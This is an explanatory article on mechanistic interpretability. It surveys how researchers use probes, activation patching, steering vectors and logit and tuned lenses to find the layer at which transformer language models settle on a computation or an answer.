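# How early in the forward pass language models commit to which computation to run

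## Three senses of commitment inside a forward pass

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which send the text through a fixed stack of layers, often a few dozen. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. Each forward pass produces the probabilities for a single next token, so writing a paragraph takes hundreds of them.

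A language model uses the same stack of layers to do arithmetic, translate French and answer questions about capital cities. Its internal state must begin to differ by type of problem at some depth, and the answer must form at some depth. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, often call such a point "commitment". The term is a metaphor, since no component explicitly signals a decision, and the "commitment layer" that a paper reports depends heavily on the measurement method.

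### What a layer does

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers. From then on, the model keeps a vector at each token position, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes it as input, computes something from it and adds the result back.

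Two kinds of component do the computing. Attention heads, many of them side by side in each layer, move information between positions: a head at one token gives a weight to each token up to that point and brings over a weighted mixture of what their streams contain. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons that works on each position separately, and researchers have traced much of the recall of stored facts to these blocks. Leaving aside some rescaling, the update at layer l is

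h_l = h_(l-1) + attention output + MLP output

where h_l is the residual stream after layer l, and the MLP takes as its input the stream to which the heads have already added theirs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum out in full: at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. What one layer adds therefore stays in the stream until another layer removes it. An early choice can survive to the end without any layer repeating it, and a late layer can also cancel it.

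After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that this step predicts the next token using only the stream at the last token of the prompt. Attention heads have to move anything computed at earlier positions to that last position. A finding about commitment therefore concerns a position in the text as well as a layer.

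Since models differ in size, researchers compare them by relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) found that layer 21 was the best layer for stopping both Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 3 7B from asking needless clarifying questions. Gemma has 26 layers and OLMo has 32, so the relative depths are 81% and 66%.

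An ordinary transformer runs every layer, head and neuron on every token. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small networks, are the exception.) "Which computation the model runs" can therefore only mean which heads and neurons affect the output. Interpretability researchers use the term "circuit" for a set of components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. Circuits don't have sharp boundaries. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, and redundant pathways outside it can perform some of the same functions.

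### Which computation, and which answer

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested models on prompts that falsely state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. A model can copy "London" from the prompt or recall "Warsaw" from its training. Yu and colleagues found individual attention heads that promote the copied city and others that promote the memorised one. They could raise the share of copied answers to 88% by scaling a single head.

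Selection here means settling whether the model copies or recalls, and the answer is "London" or "Warsaw". The two are easy to confuse because, on one prompt, each selection leads to its own answer. But if the false statement names Madrid instead, a model that copies will output "Madrid", so the answer changes while the selection stays the same.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capital-city experiment on 31 models using the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. The scores for the two city names separated decisively only in the second half of the layers. This shows when the answer emerges, but not when the model selects between copying and recall. The result is also compatible with no separate selection, since copying heads and recall components could both add their contributions, with the larger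 sum determining the answer.

Steering vectors provide evidence for a separate selection. A steering vector is a direction v that an experimenter adds to the residual stream during a run, changing the state h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. Experimenters usually build one by averaging the model's states over many examples of one behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of another. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built theirs from 7,642 examples covering 27 kinds of fact. A false answer appeared in an irrelevant sentence in half of the contexts and as a direct assertion in the other half.

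Adding the vector to Gemma 2 2B at an early layer, at the tokens of the false answer, raised the rate of memorised answers from nearly 0% to 66% on one question set. Subtracting it at a later layer made the model copy in 34% of cases where it would otherwise have recalled. Inducing recall took ten times the strength and made the text less fluent, so the vector was not a clean switch. Still, it was an average over thousands of different answers, so it can hardly encode any particular one, and it worked across questions. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) gives evidence that a single dimension of the residual stream may govern the choice between copying and recall in many models.

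### Readable, sufficient, irreversible

A choice is **readable** at a layer when a probe can decode it from that layer's state. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. The researcher trains it on runs labelled by whether the model copied or recalled, then tests it on new runs, without changing the model.

Probes take little compute, but they can overstate how committed a model is. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may find information that no later layer uses, or may respond to another property that merely correlates with the one of interest. Zavattari and colleagues ran into the second problem. From the middle layers on, their probes predicted almost perfectly whether a model was about to ask a question or act. But a classifier given only features of the prompt's text scored 0.93–0.99 on one of the models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is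 chance.

A choice is **sufficient** at a layer when copying that layer's state into another run transfers the choice to that run. Researchers test this with activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In their example, researchers save a model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by the saved one. They measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat this for the other layers and components.

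The pair of prompts determines what the patch can detect. The two landmark prompts have different answers. If both prompts instead concern the Colosseum, but one asks for its city and the other for its country, patching locates the components that settle which attribute to recall, which is a question of selection. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two results can disagree, for instance when backup heads take over from a head that the experimenter has disturbed.

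A state can become sufficient abruptly. In the small bracket-matching transformers of *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), patching repaired essentially nothing before the attention step of layer 1 and everything from that step on. In a deep model, a successful patch is weaker evidence that the patched layer itself did the necessary computation. A state saved at layer 14 includes the results of all the layers below, so a successful patch there shows only that the computation was complete by then.

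A choice is **irreversible** from the layer after which interventions no longer change it. To find that layer, the experimenter applies a patch or a steering vector at each layer in turn and notes where the output stops switching. This sense needs the most care because it always means "irreversible by this intervention". Some intervention can always change the choice. For example, overwriting the entire residual stream at the last token after the last layer must change the answer, because the unembedding has no other input.

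The layer at which a model appears to commit can change with token position alone. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) asked a 32-layer Llama model to fill in "able" or "unable" in sentences such as one about a man who slept well, "yet" was ___ to run. Patching at the token "so" or "yet" changed the reply only in the early to middle layers, while patching at the last token flipped it around layer 15. Once attention heads have carried the meaning of "yet" to later tokens, editing it at its original position no longer changes the reply, but edits at other positions still can.

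The type and strength of the intervention matter as well:

- Steering along a probe's direction changed nothing at any strength tested in *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, while patching did have an effect.
- In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at one layer altered the state there and faded within a few layers. Steering over a range of layers persisted to the output.
- Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, found that two small models absorbed most of a modest push towards a different fact within one or two layers, and gave way only when the push exceeded about 1.2 times the distance between the two facts' states.

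A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence of a fixed choice unless the same intervention, at the same strength, succeeds at an earlier layer.

### One invented model, three commitment layers

In an invented example, a 32-layer model receives two prompts. The first contains the claim that the capital of Poland is London and an instruction to answer from the text, and the model copies "London". The second contains the claim that the capital of Hungary is Madrid and an instruction to answer from general knowledge, and the model recalls "Budapest". Three teams look at the last token to find the layer where the model commits to copying or recalling.

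| Team | Experiment | Result | Reported layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trains a probe at each layer to tell copying runs from recalling runs | High accuracy from layer 8 on | 8 | 25% |
| B | Patches the state from the Poland run into the Hungary run | The Hungary run first outputs "Madrid" with a patch at layer 14 | 14 | 44% |
| C | Adds a steering vector for recall to the Poland run, at one layer at a time | The output switches to "Warsaw" up to layer 21 and stays "London" from 22 | 22 | 69% |

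All three numbers are correct. Suppose that by layer 8 the stream contains the instruction to use the text, but the layers up to 14 still have to convert it into the signal that the copying heads respond to. Team A's probe detects the instruction, and Team B's patch works once the signal is ready. The output "Madrid" comes from the Hungary prompt, which shows that the patch transferred the task of copying but not the word "London". Suppose also that the heads that fetch the city are in layers 15 to 21. After those layers the signal is no longer used, so Team C can remove it without changing the output.

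If Team B had patched at layer 25, the output of the Hungary run would also have changed, but to "London", because the state at that depth already holds the answer word and the patch would have copied it over. A paper that reported only whether the output changed could not have distinguished this result from the one Team B got.

Measurements on real models are similarly spread out, though seldom in such a neat order. For emotion recognition in one multimodal model, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that steering worked best at layer 19, probe accuracy levelled off at layer 20, and what the paper calls vocabulary commitment came at layer 23. Zavattari and colleagues found in all five of their models that they could read the decision well before they could change it. In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, their intervention changed no decisions at layers 12 and 20, 23% of them at layer 24 and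 97% at layer 28. The order can also reverse. In a vision transformer that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that patching middle-layer states changed the count, although probes could barely decode it from them. In the final layer, probes could decode the count but patching had little effect.

Some authors define commitment without reference to interventions. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), which studies transformers that classify rows of tabular data, defines stabilization depth as the earliest layer from which the predicted class stays the same as the final one. Jacopin calls a choice irrevocable when no later layer reverses it. Both definitions describe how the network behaves without intervention, so a prediction can be stable in this sense even if a small patch would overturn it.

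*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead measures commitment across the tokens of a written reply. A model that reasons for several sentences before its verdict may have a stable preference among the possible answers long before it states one. That preference develops over many forward passes, whereas commitment across layers happens within each pass.

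## Reading a model's prediction layer by layer

Researchers can follow a model's answer through a forward pass more easily than its choice of method. The unembedding turns a state into scores for the tokens that make up an answer, but no component turns a state into a label such as "copying" or "recall". Researchers therefore know much more about when answers appear than about when a model selects the computation behind them, and some have used the timing of the answer as evidence of when that selection happens.

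### The logit lens

In 2020 a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, applied the unembedding of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to its intermediate layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the result: from layer to layer, the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one. The formula is

LogitLens(h_l) = W_U · Norm(h_l)

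where h_l is the residual stream after layer l, Norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies after its last layer, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The output is one score, or logit, per token. To get probabilities, the softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

Because each layer adds to the stream, the model's real output can be written in terms of any intermediate state:

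final scores = W_U · Norm(h_l + everything that the later layers add)

The logit lens sets the second term to zero. It shows what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing, which never happens in a normal run.

A toy model with four layers shows the arithmetic. The prompt is "The opposite of hot is", the candidate next words are "the", "warm" and "cold", and the residual stream holds only two numbers. The example leaves out normalisation. The unembedding's score for "cold" is the first number, its score for "warm" is the second, and its score for "the" is the negative of their sum.

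| Layer | State | Scores: the, warm, cold | Probabilities: the, warm, cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −1) | 1, −1, 0 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | −3, 2, 1 | 0.00, 0.73, 0.27 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | −4, 1, 3 | 0.00, 0.12, 0.88 |
| 4 | (4, 1) | −5, 1, 4 | 0.00, 0.05, 0.95 |

The top token goes from "the" to "warm" to "cold", and stays "cold" from layer 3. Belrose and colleagues use "prediction depth" for the number of layers after which the top token stops changing, which here is 3 of 4, or 75%. It looks as if the model computed "warm" as a candidate and then ruled it out.

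### The tuned lens

That interpretation depends on layer 2 storing information in the same format as layer 4. Suppose layer 2 instead keeps the evidence for "cold" in the second number and the evidence for "warm" in the first, and layer 3 swaps them. The state (1, 2) would then already favour "cold", but the logit lens would show "warm".

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct such misreadings. Each layer gets its own matrix A_l and vector b_l, which translate the state before the unembedding reads it:

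TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l replaces what the later layers add with its average, because replacing it with zero would be arbitrary. The matrix A_l corrects for changes in format between layers. Belrose and colleagues found that in Pythia 12B, an open research model, the statistics of the states differ more the further apart the layers are, and that a few dimensions with very large values appear at some layers but not others.

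To fit A_l and b_l, they run the unchanged model on ordinary text and minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final probabilities p and the lens's probabilities q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over all tokens v

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the toy model, the raw reading at layer 2 diverges from the final output by 1.56 bits. A matrix that swaps the two numbers turns (1, 2) into (2, 1), gives "cold" a probability of 0.73 and cuts the divergence to 0.25 bits. If the swap also helped on the rest of the training text, the tuned lens would learn it, and the prediction depth would fall from layer 3 to layer 2 without any change to the model.

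The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next word, so it isn't rewarded for predicting better than the model does. This training also rewards the lens for producing the model's final prediction at early layers, a weakness that later studies encountered.

### How much the two lenses disagree

The tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, but the logit lens did not. On two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Belrose and colleagues also measured bias, a systematic preference for some tokens over others when averaged over a lot of text. The logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ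 by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

The gap between the logit lens and the tuned lens is largest away from the output. *Darkness Visible* (2026) scored both on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. Just past the middle of the network, the logit lens ranked the correct next token first 10.8% of the time and the tuned lens 19.0%. At the last layer both scored 39.0%. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model goes from "best" to its opposite, "worst". With the logit lens, the relevant components showed up only at layers 9 to 11, and everything earlier looked like noise. With the tuned lens, they showed up six layers earlier. A finding that a model settles something late can therefore result from the choice of lens.

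Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the residual stream that mattered most to the lens, erased them one at a time from the model's states and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens reads features the model uses, but it doesn't show that the model uses them at that layer to form the prediction the lens gives.

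Prediction depth also varies from prompt to prompt. In Pythia 12B, questions whose answers settled at deeper layers tended to be ones the model learned later in training. With the tuned lens, this correlation was positive in all eleven reported tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. On one task, matching questions to sentences that answer them, the correlation was 0.41 with the tuned lens and −0.10 with the logit lens.

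### Frequent words first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top predicted token at every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent English tokens, such as "the", in more than 75% of cases after the first layer and about 33% at the final layer. Roughly 80% of the first-layer predictions had changed by the final layer, and predictions of rare tokens almost always changed.

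Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". They argue that the early layers have little context available, so they guess based on word frequencies, and deeper layers replace these guesses with words that fit the context.

The revision is well supported, but the "guess" is less so. In early layers, the logit lens's top tokens are mostly rare ones rather than frequent ones, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure to decode early states. To test whether the tuned lens favours frequent tokens because they dominate its training, they retrained it with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers.

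That rules out one artefact, but another explanation remains. A tuned lens that can extract almost nothing from a state will minimise its training loss by outputting average word frequencies, and it needs only the vector b_l to do that. The early "guess" could therefore come from the lens even if the state contains no prediction. Gupta and colleagues report that the lens's average probability for each token closely matches the final layer's average even in early layers. They take this as a sign that the lens is faithful, but a lens that extracts almost nothing from the state would produce the same match.

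How deep a token's first appearance on top comes depends on the kind of token. Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers, which makes them easy to compare:

- Determiners such as "the" first reached the top around layer 5 in both models, on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.
- When the model completed a fact with a single token, the answer reached the top around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama.
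- When the answer took several tokens, as in "New York City", the first one reached the top only around layer 25 in both. In three-token answers, Pythia's tokens came up at about layers 27, 20 and 12.

The last result is the most informative of the three. Once "New" and "York" are in the text, "City" is nearly determined, and it appears at less than half the depth "New" needed. The first token mostly determines the answer. This holds for correct answers, but when the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers did not need more layers than single-token ones. The early appearance of determiners is less informative, because a lens that shows "the" in most early layers will be right early whenever the answer is "the".

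First appearance is also a weaker criterion than settling. In the *Darkness Visible* data, the correct token ranked first at some layer for 47% of tokens but at the last layer for only 39%, so for about one token in twelve, it ranked first and was later overtaken. Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements using the last time a token entered the top ranks and found the same ordering of word types.

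The experiments on answer options used four tasks, including MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D, and a film-review task with the answers "positive" and "negative". Each prompt included four solved examples. In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid options rose into the top ranks together, and the second half determined their order. On MMLU, the leading option kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On film reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

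This is the closest a lens has come to separating selection from answer. A state that ranks A, B, C and D above all other tokens shows that the model will answer with a letter before it shows which one. Gupta and colleagues supported this with activation patching, which doesn't depend on a lens. They copied the state at the answer position from a film-review prompt into a run on an exam question. Pythia still answered with a letter after patches at early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after patches at later layers. However, they checked only whether the output was one of those two words, not whether it was the right one for the film review, so a late patch may have carried over the finished answer along with the task.

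The tuned lens placed the transition at the same depth as patching did in three of the models, but too late in Llama 3 8B. "Neutral" was among that model's top tokens for film reviews although it wasn't an option, and a lower-case letter sometimes replaced a capital for exam questions. The model had evidently narrowed the answer down, but not to the exact tokens on the researchers' list.

### After the top token settles

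An earlier paper, *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024), studied the layers after the top token has stopped changing. It extended prediction depth to lower ranks by recording, for each place in the ranking, the layer from which the token in that place no longer changes. In one example from GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

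Over 60,000 tokens of news text, the top five places tended to settle in order, from first to fifth. An image classifier showed the same tendency, and a speech recogniser did so for the first three places. Lioubashevski and colleagues read this as a series of tasks within one forward pass, in which the layers determine the first token and then switch to determining the second, and so on. A simple classifier could identify the current task from a single state with 91.4% accuracy, against 20% by chance, even though they had balanced its training data so that depth alone wouldn't predict the task. They also took a state in which the top token had just settled and inserted it at another position, where the same token would normally have settled much later. The token then usually settled at the layer where they inserted the state. States from before the settling point almost never had this effect.

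The ordering is a sound observation about what the logit lens shows, but there are several reasons to doubt the task switch:

- First place changes only when another token takes it, usually the one in second place, and the swap unsettles second place as well. Some of the ordering therefore follows from the definition.
- The analysis included only positions where the top token had settled by 85% of the depth, which favours cases where first place settles early.
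- The copying experiment would give the same result if the copied state simply had the final token far enough in the lead.
- A GPT2-XL with random weights showed the same order up to the fourth place, and a classifier could read the "task" from it with 86.1% accuracy against 33.3% by chance.

Lioubashevski and colleagues take the last result as a sign that the mechanism is built into the architecture. But an untrained network has learned nothing, so a learned switch between tasks can't be what produces the order there. Even in their interpretation, the "tasks" are positions in one ranking of next tokens, which don't indicate whether the model is translating or adding numbers.

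### The hard decision layer

*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) makes the boldest claim about when models settle on an answer, proposing that each model commits to its answers to multiple-choice questions at one fixed layer, whatever the subject.

The experiments tested four instruction-tuned models on four datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (science questions that combine two facts), MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) and SuperGPQA (graduate level). Each dataset supplied 100 questions, reduced to four options each. At every layer, the logit lens gave a ranking of the tokens A, B, C and D at the position where the model is about to answer. The average rank r(l) is the rank after layer l of the letter the model finally chose, averaged over the questions in a dataset. The hard decision layer is the one where r(l−1) − r(l) is largest, meaning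 that the average rank of the final answer improves most there.

The table gives each model's usual layer, with the share of correct answers on CommonsenseQA. Chance is 0.25.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Relative depth | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 63% | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
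| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 69% | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The pattern is clearest in Qwen. Its accuracy jumps from chance to its final level in one step, and on QASC the average rank of the answer it eventually gives improves from 2.31 to 1.04. The jump occurs at layer 25 on all four datasets, with three, four or five options, and after fine-tuning on thousands of further questions.

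The other models fit the description less well. On CommonsenseQA, Llama gained another 0.17 after its hard decision layer and Granite gained 0.16. Fine-tuning raised Llama's later gain to 0.26. On MMLU-Pro, the letter Llama finally chose had an average rank of 1.97 at layer 18, or about second place. The definition always returns some layer, even when the answer forms gradually, because one step must be the largest.

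The layer can also change with the dataset. On SuperGPQA it moved from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. Both models did poorly on this dataset, and Llama's final accuracy of 0.32 was barely above chance, so the shifts may just be noise. After fine-tuning, Llama's layer on SuperGPQA was 18 again. With 100 questions per dataset, an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than several of the differences in the study.

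Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also note that this layer comes earlier, as a fraction of depth, in larger models. The trend rests on four models from four companies, and the models also differ in training data and number of layers. Four unrelated numbers would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, compared models of different sizes within one family, Qwen2.5, and found that the larger ones settled later, with the 32-billion-parameter versions at 55–59% of their depth. He measured something slightly different, the last layer at which the logit lens ranks a different answer above the final one, but the evidence so far doesn't support a general rule about size.

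The study used only the logit lens, which leaves two possible explanations for why accuracy is at chance before the jump. The model may not have chosen yet, or it may have chosen and stored the choice in a format that the unembedding can't read. If that format changes at a fixed layer, this would also explain why the jump stays at the same layer across datasets, numbers of options and fine-tuning. The study offers some evidence for this second explanation. When Qwen wrote out solutions to mathematical word problems, which involved no choice among lettered options, its top token also tended to settle around layer 25, though less sharply. Running a tuned lens on the same questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

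The study also tracked only the letters, which can become readable later than the winning option's position. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B to read the winning option at different points in the prompt. At the line break after the last option, before the model had reached the word "Answer", the probes could identify the winner in the middle layers. Wong and colleagues then shuffled the options' letters without changing the order of the options. At the line break, the probes still found the winning option's position but not its new letter. The letter became readable only in the late layers, at the tokens just before the answer.

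These two models therefore seem to pick an option first and look up its label afterwards. If the four models in the hard decision study work the same way, the jump may mark when the letter reaches the last token. Results with other labels fit this. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal labelled the options i, ii, iii and iv, Qwen's layer stayed at 25, but its accuracy was only 0.57 there and rose to 0.77 by the final layer. The questions were no harder, so the extra layers probably went into producing the unfamiliar labels.

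No experiment in the study changes a state to test its effect. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) ran such a test on a different model, Olmo 7B Instruct, using simple multiple-choice questions about colours. Patching at layers before 24 did not change the predicted letter. Patching at layer 24, which is 75% of the way through Olmo's 32 layers, did change it, and no later layer undid the change. This supports the idea that one layer can determine the letter. But patching also revealed important mechanisms in states that the logit lens could not yet translate into tokens.

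### Where lenses mislead

A lens can only output tokens. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that the top token at one layer may disappear a few layers later, and that information the model depends on may never appear among the top tokens. When the format is wrong, the error can be large. In Llama 3 8B, the logit lens made the middle layers' tendency to favour wrong answers look about thirty times as strong as it was in Deng's causal test.

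A tuned lens reduces such errors but can introduce its own. Deng trained one on the same kind of prompts he was studying, and the temporary preference for wrong answers shrank. When he trained it on general text instead, the preference came back. The first lens had apparently learned to map a middle-layer state that leaned towards the wrong answer straight to the right answer, which the model reached only later. Lioubashevski and colleagues similarly object that the tuned lens may hide how the lower ranks change across layers, because its training rewards agreement with the final output. This is a serious defect for studying commitment, since the lens can make an answer appear at a layer where the model has only the information needed to compute it.

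Newer lenses face the same problem in another form. The Jacobian lens, also from 2026, doesn't use a trained translation. It calculates how a small change in an intermediate state would change the final layer, then averages the result over many prompts and positions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that each calculation holds only close to the state it came from, and that the average may not resemble any individual case.

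Even a perfect lens wouldn't show when the model chose its method. As in the capital-city experiments, if an answer settles at layer 20, the model could have selected recall much earlier, or made no separate selection at all. The layer where an answer settles is at most the latest point at which the selection could have happened, and only if the selection concerns that token. A choice about a later word can leave no trace. Jacopin found that six standard methods applied to the residual stream all failed to change the rhyme a small model was going to produce.

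## Early attention heads that summarise the context

A text's language, dialect and subject affect nearly every prediction a model makes in it. These properties can determine which later components contribute to the output, even though each is compatible with thousands of next tokens. Researchers can therefore study how a model selects a computation separately from how it forms an answer, by finding a component that detects the kind of text and checking which later components depend on it.

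In GPT-2 Small, the detection begins in the first of 12 layers. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) traced it to six of the 12 attention heads in that layer. These context-summary heads spread their attention over many tokens, with only a weak preference for particular ones, and write a weighted summary of the surrounding text into the residual stream.

### Splitting attention into position and content

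An attention head computes its weights from a query at the current position and a key at each position it can attend to. Each position's attention score is the scaled dot product of the query with that position's key, and softmax turns the scores into the weights.

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. In that layer, each key is therefore roughly the sum of a token part and a position part, and so is each score. Because e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b, the weight on position i becomes a product:

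weight_i = pos_i · content(x_i) / D, where D = Σ_j pos_j · content(x_j)

Here x_i is the token at position i. The values pos_i form the positional kernel, the weights the head would give if all tokens were identical. The factor content(x_i) raises or lowers the weight for a particular token, and D is the softmax denominator.

The split isn't exact, because the model rescales each state before the heads read it, and the scaling factor depends on token and position together. Gibson approximated this step and compared the resulting attention patterns with the real ones on 100 web texts. The approximation typically moved about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong positions.

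Heads in the first layer have three kinds of kernel. Some heads attend to nearby positions, some attend about equally to the whole text, and some have a kernel that decays slowly with distance. The six context-summary heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) have the slowly decaying kind.

### Why the denominator is stable

D contains a term for every token, so changing one token changes the weights on all the others. If D were constant, each token would contribute independently, and the head's output would be the sum of those contributions.

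For a broad head, D is close to constant. It is a weighted average of the content factors, and averages over many tokens vary little. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, and their content factors had standard deviation σ, the variance of D would be

Var(D) = σ² · Σ_i pos_i²

A head that weights 100 positions equally has Σ pos_i² = 0.01, so D has a standard deviation of 0.1σ. If the head weights only four positions equally, the sum is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5σ. A weak preference for particular tokens also reduces the standard deviation of D, because it makes σ small.

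Words in real text aren't independent, so Gibson also measured D on 1,000 web texts, always with "the" as the current token. D was fairly stable within each text and similar across most texts. It varied most for heads 0, 6 and 8, which favour very common words such as "the" and "of" to different degrees, because texts differ in how many of these words they contain. Program code contains an unusual number of them and produced outliers for heads 6 and 8.

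### A weighted vote on spelling

With D nearly constant, Gibson took its value for each head from a single "calibration text" and treated it as fixed. Since the six kernels are similar, one median kernel can replace them. The heads' combined input to neuron j in the first layer's MLP is then approximately

input_j ≈ Σ_i pos_i · c_j(x_i)

c_j(t) measures the evidence that token t gives neuron j. For each of the six heads, it combines how strongly the head favours t with how far the vector the head writes for t points along the neuron's input weights, then sums the results. After calibration, c_j(t) can be computed from the model's weights alone, so a researcher can list the tokens that raise or lower a neuron's input without running the model on a large collection of text.

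Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. The 50 tokens that raise its input most include "programme", "colour", "centre", "London" and "BBC", and the 50 that lower it most include "program", "color", "center", "Texas" and "baseball". The table uses invented values for a text with four informative words, the most recent of which has the largest weight.

| Word | Evidence | Positional weight | Product |
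|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | +2 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| programme | +3 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| baseball | −2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| colour | +3 | 0.4 | +1.2 |

The sum is +1.4, so the evidence favours Commonwealth English despite the mention of baseball. If the spellings were "program" and "color", each at −3, the sum would be −2.2. Word order affects the sum only through the weights. Swapping "BBC" and "colour" lowers it from +1.4 to +1.1.

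In the real model, hundreds of tokens share the weight, and the neuron also receives input from the current token and the other heads. Gibson tested the approximation by comparing it with the six heads' actual input to each neuron on 1,000 web texts. For the median neuron, the correlation was 0.95, and the approximation left 14% of the variance unexplained. It was less accurate on the Bible, where the unusual share of common words made it underestimate the input to a neuron for religious text.

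Other neurons respond to astronomy or code. Some, including neuron 704, were inactive on the calibration text, so the method detects more than that text's own properties. The dialect can be read from a single neuron by the end of the first layer, at 8% of the model's depth. This evidence does not show which later components respond to these neurons.

### The German neuron

Evidence of such a response comes from Pythia 70M, the smallest of the Pythia models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had found what they call context neurons in these models, mostly in the middle layers. One was active on French text, for example, and another on the word "return" only in code written in Go.

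A first-layer neuron in Pythia could not do this. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, the attention heads and MLP in each Pythia layer read the residual stream in parallel, unlike in GPT-2, so the first MLP receives only the current token.

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a neuron in Pythia 70M that is active on German text. It is in the fourth of the model's six layers, at 67% of the depth, so it is not early. Neurons in later layers recognise sequences of tokens that are common in German, usually pieces of words, and raise the probability of the token that completes them, but only if the German neuron is active.

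Addition is enough to build such a gate. A neuron sums its inputs and, roughly, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a familiar sequence supplies +2, the German neuron supplies +2, and the later neuron has a built-in offset of −3. Either input alone leaves the total at −1, so the output is zero. Both together bring the total to +1, so the neuron outputs 1.

To test the German neuron's importance, Quirke and colleagues held it at its average value on English text. The model's loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the correct next tokens, rose by more than 10% on German text. They then separated the neuron's direct effect on the output from its effect through later components. They measured the direct effect by disabling the neuron while restoring the normal activations of all later components. For the indirect effect, they left the neuron unchanged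 and gave the later components the activations they have when it is disabled.

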